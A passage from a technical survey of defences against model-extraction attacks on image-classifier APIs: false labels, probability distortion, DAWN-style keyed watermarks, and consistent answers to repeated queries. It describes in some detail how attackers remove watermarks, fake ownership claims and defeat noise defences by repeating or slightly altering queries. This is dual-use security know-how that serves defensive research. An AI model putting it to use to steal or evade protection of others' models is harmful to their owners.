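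s = ½ · erfc((|z − c| − d) / d)

where erfc, the complementary error function, falls smoothly from 2 to 0. A query at the centre of the class scores 0.92, one on the edge of the circle scores 0.5, and one far away scores almost nothing.

The API adds up these scores for each class. It counts only queries inside the circle, and it skips any that land within a small radius r of one it has already counted, so near-duplicates add nothing. The cumulative sensitivity is

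(r/d)² · Σ s²

which is roughly the fraction of the circle that the user's queries have covered. Once it passes a threshold, the API begins to falsify answers inside the circle. Chen and colleagues mostly used a radius of 0.005 and a threshold of 0.2. Queries outside the circle get altered probabilities from the start, but their top class stays the same.

Whether an owner should protect the boundary or the centre may depend on how far the attacker has got. An attacker who already has a decent copy learns most from inputs that the copy classifies with low confidence, which lie near the boundary, while one starting from nothing needs clear examples of each class. With ordinary photographs, the choice may matter less than either paper implies, since Pal and colleagues gained little from selecting queries carefully on CIFAR-10.

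### Which wrong class to name

The simplest wrong answer is a class chosen at random, but training averages out such errors, as it does with uniform flipping. Wrong answers damage the copy more if they follow a pattern it can learn.

The wrong model in Adaptive Misinformation produces such a pattern. The owner trains it on the same images as the protected model, but with the loss −log(1 − g_y(x)), where g_y(x) is the probability it gives to the correct class y. The loss is near zero when that probability is near zero and grows without limit as the probability approaches one, so the model learns to give the correct class a low probability. Because the model is a fixed function of the image, similar images tend to get similar wrong answers, and the copy learns a consistent mistake.

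Another advantage Kariyappa and Qureshi stress is that the false answer does not depend on the true one. For comparison, they increased the distortion in Prediction Poisoning until the top class was wrong for every honest user. Copies trained on these answers were still close to 50% accurate on MNIST and Flowers-17, because the distorted probabilities remained closely related to the real ones.

AMAO uses label-flipping poisoning, a technique that attackers developed to corrupt other people's training data, to pick the queries and labels that should mislead the copy most. For a user classified as malicious, the API falsifies one answer in every group of M queries, with M = 16 in the main experiments. It selects the query with the largest gap between the probabilities of the most and least probable classes, and returns the least probable class. For example, if the selected query is a picture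 that the model classifies as a dog with near certainty, and "truck" is the least probable class, the API returns "truck". When the API returns probabilities, it swaps the highest and the lowest.

The API must decide whether to falsify each query's label as it arrives, before seeing the rest of the group. Jiang and colleagues treat this as the classic problem of hiring the best applicant when each must be accepted or rejected on the spot. The standard solution for a group of M queries is to observe the first M/e, about a third of them, without falsifying any. The API then falsifies the first later query whose gap exceeds all the earlier ones, or the last query if none does. For groups of 16, this picks the query with the largest gap a little under 40% of the time. AMAO also stores the falsified images and uses a perceptual hash, a short code that similar images share, to return the same false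 label when a similar image arrives.

Jiang and colleagues ran Knockoff Nets and two attacks based on slightly altered images against classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With hard labels, they compared AMAO with DAWN, which chooses false labels without regard to the damage they do. When both defences falsified one answer in 16, the copies were less accurate under AMAO. But AMAO also trains the protected model to resist adversarial examples, and that alone made copies less accurate, especially with hard labels. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of choosing the labels differently.

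The theory of random flips suggests that the wrong labels alone should have a modest effect. Suppose the API falsifies one answer in 16 at random and always replaces a given class with the same wrong one, which is the worst case for the attacker. By the formula for the gap between the right label and the most likely wrong one, the attacker then needs about 1.3 times as many queries. AMAO does not choose at random which queries to answer wrongly, so it could slow the attacker more. But if it labels an obvious dog "truck", a half-trained copy's prediction will differ especially strongly from the API's answer, which could help an attacker find the error.

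A false answer can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the copy return a chosen class whenever its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. HoneypotNet (Yixu Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the protected model's last layer with one that produces slightly poisoned probabilities. The owner trains this layer against a simulated copy, aiming to give honest users the right class while planting the backdoor in any model trained on the outputs. The attacker's queries need not contain the trigger, because it is a faint pattern that already tends to push images towards the chosen class, and the poisoned answers strengthen that tendency. The owner can later use the trigger to recognise a copy or make it fail.

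### Distorting the probabilities but keeping the top class

A larger group of defences is meant to mislead the attacker while returning the same top class as before. The best known is Prediction Poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2019. It alters the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the copy's weights. The API mixes the true probabilities with a second set, computed so that the resulting gradient points as far as possible from the true one. The owner chooses how much of the second set to mix in, though a large enough share changes the top class. ModelGuard instead computes the probabilities that most increase the copy's training error, within a limit on how far they may differ from the true ones.

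Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix* (2024), avoid repeating this computation for every query by multiplying the model's probabilities by a fixed table with one row and one column per class. Each row sets how much of one class's probability the API moves to each of the others. They learn the table in advance by training a simulated copy alongside it, adjusting the entries to harm the copy while keeping the original top class for honest users. They prove that training on the resulting answers is equivalent to training on mislabelled data with some examples weighted more heavily than others.

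The label can change even when the largest number in each row is the one for that row's own class. Suppose the row for dog moves 40% of its probability to cat, while the row for cat moves only 10% to dog. A prediction of 0.99 dog and 0.01 cat becomes about 0.60 and 0.40, so the label is still dog, but a prediction of 0.60 dog and 0.40 cat becomes 0.40 and 0.60, so the label changes to cat. Wu and colleagues therefore include the original label in what they optimise.

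QUEEN falsifies its answers by gradient reversal. The owner trains several shadow models on parts of the training data and averages the predictions of some of them to estimate what the copy would currently predict, h. If the true probabilities are y, the API returns

y′ = 2h − y

With the usual training loss, the correction to the copy's prediction is proportional to the returned answer minus h. An honest answer gives a correction of y − h, which the false answer reverses, since (2h − y) − h = −(y − h). For example, suppose the shadow models predict 0.5 dog, 0.3 cat and 0.2 deer, and the honest answer is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The API returns 0.3 dog, 0.4 cat and 0.3 deer, which lowers the copy's probability for dog when it should rise. If the formula produces a negative number, the API returns the valid set of probabilities whose correction is closest to the reversed direction.

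An attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the top class alone. Chen and colleagues ran the attack with and without the probabilities, again using Knockoff Nets and 50,000 queries. The table gives the copy's accuracy.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, all probabilities | CIFAR-10, top class only | CUB-200, all probabilities | CUB-200, top class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 83.8% | 80.8% | 73.1% |
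| Prediction Poisoning | 84.6% | 83.8% | 67.2% | 73.1% |
| ModelGuard | 74.9% | 83.8% | 54.0% | 73.1% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 83.2% | 82.1% | 77.1% | 68.2% |
| QUEEN | 10.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 69.9% |

QUEEN reduces the copy to guessing if the attacker trains on the probabilities as they come. If the attacker uses only the top class, the copy reaches 81.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 2.6 points less than with no defence. Chen and colleagues ran Prediction Poisoning and ModelGuard at settings that never change the top class, so these defences have no effect on an attacker who uses only that class. Under ModelGuard, training on the top class alone gives a copy that is nearly nine points more accurate on CIFAR-10, and 19 points more accurate on CUB-200, than training on the full probabilities.

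A defence that always keeps the top class can therefore, at most, force a sensible attacker back to using hard labels. The owner can do this more simply by returning only hard labels, which in these experiments lowered the copy's accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10, 7.7 on CUB-200 and 12.3 on CIFAR-100. Hard labels don't suit customers who need the probabilities, for instance to decide when to ask a human. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that defences that alter the probabilities, including theirs, are also unsuitable for these customers, because the API no longer returns the model's real confidence.

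These defences can also be slow. For 1,000 queries, Chen and colleagues measured 1.3 seconds with no defence, 2.5 with ModelGuard, 4.3 with QUEEN and 30.8 with Prediction Poisoning, which computes gradients for every answer.

The two defences in the table that change some top classes were the only ones that hurt an attacker who read nothing but the top class, and they did so by only about two to five points. Defending an API that returns only labels therefore depends on finding the right queries to answer wrongly.

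### Whether attackers' queries look unusual

Adaptive Misinformation and AMAO can mislead an attacker only if the attacker's queries look different from honest ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi assert that the queries in every existing attack do. As evidence, they show that a CIFAR-10 classifier was much less confident on photographs from CIFAR-100, and on Jacobian-based queries, than on CIFAR-10's own test images. But those test images come from the same collection as the training data, so they are about as familiar to the classifier as honest queries could be. Real customers' queries can be less familiar, because they include photographs that are blurred, taken from odd angles or of objects the owner never thought of.

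Many attackers can also obtain familiar images. Wu and colleagues object that if an attacker's queries match the distribution of honest queries, a detector either misses the attack or raises false alarms about honest users. Jiang and colleagues concede that AMAO is less effective against someone who has the original training images without their labels. Such an attacker is realistic, since a hospital that uses a rival's diagnostic service has plenty of suitable scans and lacks only the annotations. Podhajski and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had data from the right source when they tested a graph-network attack.

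Even when most queries are out-of-distribution, those that pass the detector are the most like the training data and probably the most useful to the attacker. The API answers them correctly and gives false labels to images that have little to do with the task, where Rolnick and colleagues found that false labels do less damage. This may be another reason why Adaptive Misinformation hindered the attacker so little in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The defense can still work when hardly any queries pass, as seems to have happened with the flowers, because the attacker then has too few correct answers to learn from. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that an attacker would in any case need a much larger budget to collect enough correct answers.

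An attacker can also get past AMAO's per-user score by mixing attack queries with honest-looking ones. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this would be too expensive. They assume that the detector is right 80% of the time and that the owner treats users as malicious once it flags 10% of their queries, so the attacker would have to make 87.5% of all queries look honest. But if the detector is also wrong about 20% of honest images, it would flag 20% of an ordinary customer's queries, and the owner would treat nearly every customer as malicious. If the owner raised the limit to 40%, the attacker could use one query in three for the attack.

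Jiang and colleagues also reply that an attacker is unlikely to have so many honest-looking images. An attacker who had them would not need the attack queries, because the honest-looking images make a better training set and the API would label them correctly.

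## Relabelling with a secret key so that a copy can be recognised

An owner who only wants to recognise copies, not degrade them, doesn't have to distinguish attackers from honest customers, because a few wrong labels in every customer's answers are enough to mark any copy. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known scheme of this kind.

In earlier watermarking schemes, the owner trained the protected model to give odd answers to a secret set of strange images, which identify a stolen model file. A thief who trains a copy through the API never sends those images, so the copy doesn't learn the odd answers. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports that, on four datasets, copies trained on hard labels agreed closely with the protected models but matched the secret labels no more often than chance. DAWN instead puts wrong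 labels on images the thief has chosen, so those labels end up in the copy's training data.

### How the API chooses and alters an answer

The owner generates a secret key K for the model. For each query x, the API computes HMAC(K, x), a keyed hash. This is a string of 256 bits that looks random but is always the same for the same key and input, and that nobody can predict without the key. The API splits the string in half and reads each half as a number between 0 and 2^128 − 1. It relabels the query if

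first half of HMAC(K, x) < ρ · 2^128

where ρ is the relabelling rate. The number is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, so the API relabels a fraction ρ of all inputs.

The other half of the hash determines the false label. It drives a Fisher–Yates shuffle, a standard method of putting a list in random order, which the API applies to the model's probabilities. Suppose the honest answer is 0.70 dog, 0.15 cat and 0.08 deer, with small amounts for other classes. After shuffling these three, the API might return 0.08 dog, 0.70 cat and 0.15 deer, which changes the label to "cat". The false answer contains the same numbers as the honest one, so it looks just as confident. The shuffle only has to include the most probable classes. (A 128-bit number is large enough to pick any ordering of up to 34 of them.)

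Sometimes the shuffle leaves the top class in place. This happens one time in ten when it covers ten classes, and half the time when it covers two. The label is then correct and useless as evidence, because any good model would give it too. Szyller and colleagues require every label used as evidence to differ from the protected model's own, but they don't explain how the shuffle should guarantee this. The owner could shuffle again until the top class moves, or leave these queries out of the record and compensate by raising ρ by a ninth for ten classes or doubling it for two.

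The hash depends only on the key and the input, so repeating a query returns the same answer on every account. But changing one pixel produces an unrelated hash, so DAWN can hash a simplified version of a hidden layer's activations instead of the image. Szyller and colleagues still hashed the image itself when they tested the scheme against extraction attacks.

### Why the copy remembers

Nothing connects one relabelled image with the next, so a large network can fit them only by memorising each as a separate exception.

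Szyller and colleagues measured this by training seven networks on image collections in which 250 images had false labels. At their most accurate, six of the networks repeated 70% to 99% of the false labels. The seventh, a very small network for handwritten digits, learned neither the false labels nor the digits.

An attacker can use training methods that discourage memorising, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. With strong dropout, a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network repeated 25% of the false labels instead of 92%, while its accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%. Dropout had no such effect on larger networks for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

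An attacker can use held-out API answers to find settings that work, because at DAWN's rates more than 99% of the answers are unaltered. The attacker therefore doesn't need the extra, correctly labelled images that Szyller and colleagues argue are necessary, but still can't measure how much of the watermark remains.

### From wrong labels to proof

The API records each account's relabelled queries and their false labels as that account's trigger set. If the owner suspects that a model behind someone else's API is a copy, a judge sends it the trigger images and counts how many of the false labels it returns. The tolerated error rate e is the largest share of these labels that the model can fail to return and still count as a copy.

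An innocent model might repeat some of the labels by luck. Szyller and colleagues assume that it matches each one with probability 1/k, where k is the number of classes. For a trigger set of n images, the probability that an innocent model fails the test is then

P = Σ C(n, i) · ((k − 1)/k)^i · (1/k)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to ⌊e·n⌋

Here i is the number of labels missed and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which ones. With ten classes, 109 trigger images and e = 0.5, a model that was not copied would have to match at least 55 false labels to be mistaken for a copy, and it would match about 11 by chance. The formula gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for such a mistake.

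The probability of a false match has to be this small because the owner doesn't know which account the thief used and must test the trigger sets of all of them. Szyller and colleagues assumed a service with a million accounts and wanted the chance of any false match to stay below 2⁻⁶⁴, about one in 18 quintillion. Each test's chance of a false match must then be below 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶. A match also identifies the account that made the queries.

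Raising the tolerated error rate, e, would catch copies that have memorised less, such as those trained with dropout. Szyller and colleagues suggest e = 0.8 for these, with 250 trigger images, and still consider the proof reliable. For ten classes, however, their formula implies that a model that is not a copy has a nearly two in a million chance of being flagged, so testing a million accounts would wrongly flag one or two.

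The assumed match rate of 1/k may also be too low, which would overstate the owner's evidence. A shuffle limited to the most probable classes produces plausible mistakes, and another honestly trained model may make the same ones. For a model with 256 classes, the formula requires only 27 trigger images. If an innocent model matched each false label 10% of the time instead of 0.4%, the chance of a false match across a million accounts would be about 6%. The owner can check for this by testing the trigger sets on independently trained models.

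Szyller and colleagues use commitments to stop the owner from inventing a trigger set after seeing the suspect's model. A commitment is a cryptographic hash that fixes some content without revealing it. The owner publishes time-stamped commitments to the protected model and to every trigger set, and adds new ones as customers send more queries. The judge checks that the model and trigger set match their commitments and that the model's commitment came first. The judge also runs the trigger images through the protected model to confirm that its labels differ from the false ones. An accused developer can still win by producing a commitment to their own model that is older than the owner's.

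### Rates and results

The relabelling rate follows from the size of the trigger set and from N, the smallest number of queries that would give an attacker a usable copy:

ρ = n / N

For a five-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, Szyller and colleagues took N to be 25,600. The owner needs 109 wrong labels among them, so the rate is 109/25,600, or 0.426%. (The paper's text prints this ratio upside down, but its table has the right values.)

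They calculated rates for six networks, then attacked the three smaller ones using a few real images that they altered repeatedly. They attacked the larger networks, which use the 34-layer ResNet-34 design, by running Knockoff Nets with ImageNet photographs. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs in 43 classes, and Caltech-256 contains photographs of objects in 256 classes.

| Protected model | Queries (N) | Trigger set | Relabelling rate | Copy's accuracy without DAWN | Copy's accuracy with DAWN | False labels repeated |
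|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers | 25,600 | 109 | 0.426% | 95% | 78.93% | 100% |
| GTSRB, 5 layers | 25,520 | 47 | 0.184% | 61.00% | 61.43% | 98.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 160,000 | 109 | 0.068% | 60.03% | 60.95% | 71.17% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 100,000 | 47 | 0.047% | 97.43% | 97.72% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 100,000 | 109 | 0.109% | 88.27% | 88.41% | 100% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-34 | 100,000 | 27 | 0.027% | 72.74% | 71.98% | 93.54% |

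Models with more classes need smaller trigger sets because lucky matches are rarer. All six copies repeated more than half of the false labels, which was enough to identify them at e = 0.5. (For the larger GTSRB network, the paper gives 100% in its main results but 72.54% in an appendix. Both pass.)

Five of the six copies changed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so DAWN marks a copy without making it much worse. The MNIST copy, however, lost 16 points. Szyller and colleagues don't explain the drop, and the theory of random flips predicts almost no effect from 0.4% wrong labels. The attacker built this copy from only 100 real images, so its accuracy may vary a lot between runs.

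These low rates depend on the owner's estimate of N. At the rate in the table for the larger CIFAR-10 network, Pal and colleagues' attacker with 10,000 queries would receive about 11 wrong labels, a tenth of the number needed. To mark that copy equally well, the owner would have to relabel 1.09% of all answers. Podhajski and colleagues copied graph networks with 100 queries, fewer than the 109 wrong labels needed to mark a ten-class model. An owner can settle for less certainty, especially with few customers, but DAWN suits models that take many queries to copy.

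Sybil accounts, which are many accounts under one attacker's control, cause a similar problem. The API gives the same false labels whichever account sends the query, so the copy still learns all of them, but each account's trigger set is smaller. Szyller and colleagues propose raising the relabelling rate in proportion to the number of accounts they expect an attacker to use. In their example, the Caltech-256 model, allowing for 35 accounts keeps the rate below 1%, but this is their most favourable case. The same allowance for the MNIST model would mean relabelling about 15% of answers.

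### Removing or hiding the watermark

DAWN does not protect against a thief who keeps the copy private, because the owner cannot test it. A company could use a copied model inside its own products for years without exposing it through an API.

A thief who offers the copy to the public can try to recognise the judge's queries and answer them differently. Looking up each incoming image in a table of the stolen training images takes about 30 to 45 milliseconds. Szyller and colleagues add a little noise to the trigger images, which prevents an exact match and still leaves all six copies above the 50% threshold. The thief then has to search for the nearest stored image, which took over seven seconds per query among 100,000 ImageNet photographs. That search compared the query with every image in turn, and an index like those used by image-search services would be much faster.

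The thief can also discard a little over half of the API's answers at random, since false labels look like correct ones. This removes a little over half of the trigger set, so the copy falls below the 50% threshold. Szyller and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the thief needs more data, but for a thief with plenty of photographs it only about doubles the cost of the queries.

Second extraction requires no further queries to the owner's API. The thief collects new images, labels them with the first copy, and trains another copy on the result. The first copy memorised false labels for particular images, so it labels new images normally and doesn't pass the errors on. Szyller and colleagues tried this with another 100,000 ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, the new copy repeated only 11.88% of the false labels, about the rate expected by chance, and its accuracy was 84.85%, down from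 88.41% for the first copy. On the other two large models, accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. Fine-tuning the first copy on its own labels for new images, instead of training another from scratch, worked about as well.

Second extraction reduced the copy's accuracy more when the attacker had few real images. The MNIST copy fell from 71% to 49%, for example, and the five-layer GTSRB copy from 51% to 30%. Szyller and colleagues conclude that DAWN protects models for which data are scarce, such as medical scan classifiers, but not models that an attacker can copy with ordinary photographs.

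They also tested a version of pruning that sets randomly chosen weights of the copy to zero. With half its weights pruned, the larger GTSRB copy was still 97.41% accurate but repeated only a third of the false labels. This contradicts their conclusion that pruning heavy enough to remove the watermark makes the copy useless.

In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested DAWN against a smoothing attack, in which the attacker sends several altered versions of each image and averages the answers. If each version gets its own hash, the true answers outweigh the rare false one in the average. On CIFAR-10, the share of false labels that the copy repeated fell from 49.11% to 6.45%, while its accuracy hardly changed. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the share fell from 45.48% to 0.24%, and accuracy fell by about five points. The starting values are low probably because Xu and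 colleagues assumed that only half of all queries came from the attacker, so the copy was never trained on the other recorded labels. The attack needs several times as many queries, but no new images.

### False ownership claims

The calculation of P assumes that an innocent model matches the false labels only by luck, but a dishonest accuser can arrange for it to match most of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, show how to do this with adversarial examples. This works because an image altered to fool one model often fools others trained on similar data.

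The accuser uses DAWN's rule to compute a false label for each of a set of ordinary images. The accuser then alters each image slightly until their own model gives it that label, and publishes a commitment to the altered images. When a competitor later trains a model on similar data, that model tends to give the altered images the same false labels, and the accuser presents these as proof of theft. The time stamps do not help the competitor, because the accuser did commit first.

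The altered images must still produce the required false labels when the judge recomputes the hash. With the hidden-layer version of DAWN, more than 88% of them did, and the accuser can drop the rest. The judge cannot confirm that a customer sent the images. Even if there were a way to check, the accuser could open an account and send them.

The judge's comparison with the protected model should expose a simple version of this fraud, because the accuser's own model also gives the false labels. Liu and colleagues point out that the accuser can avoid detection by retraining that model on the altered images with their correct labels, so that it classifies them correctly while other people's models still fail. They tested several well-known ownership schemes and report that false claims succeeded against all of them, including claims on the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print*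 (2025) describes the same fraud against fingerprints and proposes a fingerprint designed to resist it.

A stricter threshold makes false claims harder but helps thieves escape detection. Liu and colleagues describe setting the threshold at the highest match rate among independent models, the lowest among known copies, or an average over both groups, and they consider the average the most sensible in practice. DAWN's matches may therefore be enough for an honest owner to conclude that a model is a copy, but they are weaker evidence in a court that can't assume the owner is honest.

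### Watermarks that spread beyond single images

Second extraction defeats DAWN because each false label is tied to a single image. Recent schemes instead train the copy on a general pattern, which a model extracted from that copy can learn along with the rest of its behaviour.

Xu and colleagues' Neural Honeytrace works at the API without retraining the protected model. The owner makes watermark images by splicing together photographs from the training data and assigns them a target class. For each query, the API measures how close the activations of the model's last feature layer are to those of the watermark images. The closer they are, the more the API shifts the probabilities towards the target class, and the more likely it is to return that class as the label. A copy trained on these answers learns to associate the watermark features with the target class without seeing a watermark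 image. The owner can then test a suspected copy with as many new watermark images as needed.

In the worst of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the copy still gave the target class for 36.6% of watermark images. On CUB-200, the lowest figure was 25.6%. Xu and colleagues calculate that an owner would need 590 test queries in that case, compared with 6.7 million for DAWN. DAWN's test therefore fails in practice, since no trigger set is anywhere near that large.

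Neural Honeytrace also makes copies less accurate, which DAWN mostly does not. A copy made with plain Knockoff Nets on CUB-200 reached 42.61% accuracy under Neural Honeytrace, compared with 73.62% under DAWN. But the protected model's own accuracy was 80.13%, about two points lower than under three other watermarks in the comparison. The stronger watermark therefore gives honest customers more wrong answers than DAWN would.

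Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, put the watermark back inside the protected model but train the watermark to survive extraction. The owner trains a simulated copy on the protected model's answers and measures how well the copy reproduces the watermark. The owner then adjusts the protected model so that the next simulated copy should reproduce the watermark better. For CIFAR-10, the watermark was a faint pattern that made the model label pictures of trucks "frog".

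When the attacker trained on hard labels, the copies reproduced the T2S watermark on 97.56% of trigger images for CIFAR-10 and 68.68% for CIFAR-100. An older watermark, which the owner trains into the model without a simulated copy, scored zero on both. The T2S watermark also survived second extraction, which defeats DAWN, with a success rate of 99.93% on CIFAR-10 in a test with soft labels. It lowered the protected model's accuracy from 90.05% to 89.54%, and the API doesn't have to falsify answers to ordinary queries.

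T2S was weaker when the new model also learned from correct labels. When Mei and colleagues trained a smaller network on both the protected model's probabilities and the true labels, the watermark's success rate fell to 73.87% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of nearly 19 points over five runs. A thief who can label some images independently may be able to weaken the watermark.

Removal attacks have improved too. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) introduces one that lowered the success rates of existing watermarks by at least 88.79%. It also proposes a watermark tied to a whole class instead of individual images. This watermark kept a success rate of at least 70.15% after both extraction and the removal attack.

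These newer watermarks need more preparation than DAWN. T2S requires access to the training data and more training, whereas an owner can add DAWN to an existing API with little more than a secret key and a record of the relabelled queries.

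## Giving near-duplicate queries the same answer

An attacker can often remove false labels by sending the same query several times. Suppose a two-class API flips each answer independently with probability 20%. If the attacker sends one input nine times and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong only when at least five answers are false, or about 2% of the time. To keep false labels hidden, the owner has to give the same answer to repeated queries and to queries whose differences are too small to matter to a user.

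### Removing false labels by repetition

Sending every query nine times multiplies the attacker's costs by nine. An attacker with plenty of photographs would do better to send new ones, because at a 20% flip rate about 2.8 times as many distinct queries make up for the false labels. Repetition suits attackers who have few inputs or who need particular labels to be right. In a line search for the decision boundary, for example, one wrong label sends the search into the wrong half of the segment. At a 20% flip rate, ten steps all get correct labels only 11% of the time. Sending the query nine times at each step raises this to 82%.

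An attacker needs even fewer repeated queries to remove a watermark, because its false labels are rare. If an API relabelled one answer in a thousand and made a new random choice for every query, an attacker could send each image twice and discard those whose two answers disagreed. The attacker would discard about 0.2% of the images, and only about one in a million would get a false label both times.

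*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses repeated queries against defences that add random noise. For a linear model with n features, the attacker creates n + 1 queries, none of which is a combination of the others, and sends each one r times. Averaging the r answers to each query removes most of the noise and leaves n + 1 equations, enough to solve for the model's n weights and its constant term. For a neural network, the attacker trains a copy on the averaged answers. The attacker doesn't have to know the noise level in advance. They start with r = 2, use the spread of the answers to estimate how far the average could be from the true value, and double r until that margin is small enough.

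Yan and colleagues tried query flooding on BDPL, the defence that randomises answers close to the decision boundary. They used BDPL to protect a linear classifier and a small neural network on each of four public tables with 5 to 112 features. The copies' fidelity stayed above 80% on every table, close to the result without a defence. BDPL protected the models well at first but lost most of its effect as r grew.

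These results probably make BDPL look weaker than it is. Yan and colleagues set its privacy parameter ε to 1, at which BDPL flips only 16% of the answers near the boundary, and seven repeats then recover the right label more than 98% of the time. Zheng and colleagues, who designed BDPL, mainly used ε = 0.01, which gives a flip rate of 46%. At that rate, it takes about 840 repeats to be right 98% of the time. (*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) puts the rate at 48%, which would mean about 2,600 repeats, but BDPL's formula gives 46.5%.)

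As designed, BDPL would also defeat exact repeats, because it stores its randomised answers. Yan and colleagues never mention stored answers, so they presumably attacked a version without them. A fidelity of 80% is not surprising in itself, because most of the test inputs lie far from the boundary, where BDPL changes nothing. An earlier paper on the same attack, *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020), notes that copies of BDPL-protected models approach 90% when the attacker sends many queries.

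Yan and colleagues propose to counter the attack by increasing the noise. The API estimates how much each user's queries have revealed about the model, L, and lowers ε as this approaches a limit L_t:

ε = √(p · (L_t − L))

where p is a constant that spreads a fixed total of ε over the whole range. In their example, ε starts at 1, falls to 0.5 when a user has reached three quarters of the limit, and to 0.1 at 99% of it. Applied to BDPL, those values mean flip rates of 16%, 25% and 39%. In their tests this held copies to an accuracy of between 50% and 60%, little better than guessing between two classes. But honest customers who send many queries also approach the limit and get noisier answers. Yan and colleagues concede that the method slows the attack without ruling it out.

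### Altering the query slightly

BDPL's store matches only exact repeats of a query, so an attacker who changes one feature by 0.0001 gets a new random answer. The attacker can run the whole query-flooding attack with changes this small.

Against a linear classifier, an attacker can use the randomness itself to find the boundary with far fewer queries. If the attacker sends ten slight variations of one query, the answers all agree outside BDPL's zone. Inside it, at a flip rate of 46%, they all agree only about 0.2% of the time, so ten queries are enough to tell whether a point lies in the zone. The zone extends equally far on both sides of the boundary, so the attacker can find its two edges by line search and take the midpoint. With ten steps for each edge, this takes 200 queries and locates the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. Establishing a single label by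 majority vote takes four times as many queries. Raising the flip rate increases the number of queries a majority vote needs, but also makes the zone easier to detect.

With photographs, the attacker can use the smoothing attack, which Xu and colleagues credit to Lukas and colleagues (2022). It averages the answers to several altered versions of each photograph. The attack removed most of DAWN's watermark from a copied CIFAR-10 model, which suggests that each altered version got its own hash.

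Smoothing also weakened three watermarks that the owner trains into the protected model. EWE's success rate fell from 39.9% to 2.1%, and that of MEA-Defender, the strongest of the three, fell from 61.8% to 15.6%. Xu and colleagues' own method, Neural Honeytrace, had a success rate of 65.0% before smoothing and 68.8% after. A false label survives averaging if the API treats similar inputs alike. Altered versions of one photograph have similar features, so Neural Honeytrace pushes them similarly towards its target class, and averaging the answers doesn't remove that push.

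### Storing answers or computing them from a key

The simplest way to be consistent is to look up each query before answering it, as BDPL does. BDPL stores only the answers it has randomised, because the others never change.

Storing a 32-byte hash and a one-byte label for each of a billion queries takes only about 33 gigabytes. But all the owner's servers have to share the store, and the owner can't safely delete old entries, because an attacker could repeat an old query to get a new draw. BDPL stores only the answers to queries inside the zone, which creates another weakness. For a table with 113 features, a repeated query outside the zone takes 226 extra runs of the model every time, while one inside takes none. An attacker who times the replies may be able to tell the two apart, and so find the edges of the zone without comparing labels. The owner can prevent this by storing every answer.

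A keyed hash like DAWN's makes the store unnecessary, because any server that has the key computes the same answer every time. The same method would work for BDPL. The API would read the hash as a fraction between 0 and 1 and flip the label whenever the fraction is below the flip rate.

Updating the model is riskier with this method. Szyller and colleagues generate a new key for each model, so an update moves the false labels to different images. An attacker who kept the old answers can send the same queries again and compare the labels. The update will also change some of the protected model's real labels, which makes the false ones harder to pick out, but the attacker can discard every image whose label changed.

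Neither method by itself handles altered inputs, so Szyller and colleagues propose hashing a coarse description of the input. The API computes HMAC(K, M(x)) instead of HMAC(K, x), where M(x) is the description of query x. If a photograph and its altered version have the same description, they get the same hash, so the API makes the same decision about whether to relabel them and shuffles their probabilities in the same way.

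The same shuffle does not always produce the same label. Suppose the probabilities for a photograph are 0.70 dog, 0.12 cat and 0.11 deer, and the shuffle moves the highest probability to the class in second place, so the API returns "cat". If a tiny change to the photograph makes deer more probable than cat, the same shuffle returns "deer". An owner can avoid this by using the hash to choose a class directly from a fixed list, though the false label may then be less plausible.

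### Describing an input by its activations

DAWN takes its description from the protected model. The owner picks a layer in the middle of the network, the target layer, and prepares the mapping once:

1. Run a set of training images, for example 5,000, through the model and record the activations of the target layer. If the layer has 100 features, this gives 100 lists of 5,000 numbers.
2. Find the median of each list.

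For every query, the API then runs the model as usual, compares each of the 100 activations with the median for that feature, and writes 1 if the activation is higher and 0 otherwise. The resulting 100-bit code goes into the keyed hash.

Suppose three of the features have medians of 0.40, 1.20 and 2.00, and a photograph produces activations of 0.90, 0.70 and 2.50. Its bits are 1, 0 and 1. A slightly altered version might produce 0.88, 0.73 and 2.46, which gives the same bits. Using the median splits the training images in half on each bit, so every bit helps to tell images apart.

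The method needs no second network and little extra computation, since the model calculates these activations anyway. An attacker without the protected model also can't compute the code for an image, and so can't check in advance which changes would alter it.

Its weakness is that every bit has to match. A cryptographic hash gives unrelated results for two codes that differ in a single bit, so 99 matching bits out of 100 are no better than 50. The table below shows how often a whole code survives an alteration if each bit flips independently with the given probability.

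| Bits in the code | Possible codes | Code survives if each bit flips 0.1% of the time | Code survives if each bit flips 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 98% | 82% |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 95% | 61% |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 90% | 37% |

Real bits don't flip independently. Almost any alteration may change the code of an image with several activations close to their medians, while another image's code may never change. If the flips are concentrated in a few images, more codes stay unchanged overall than the table suggests.

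### The test on MNIST

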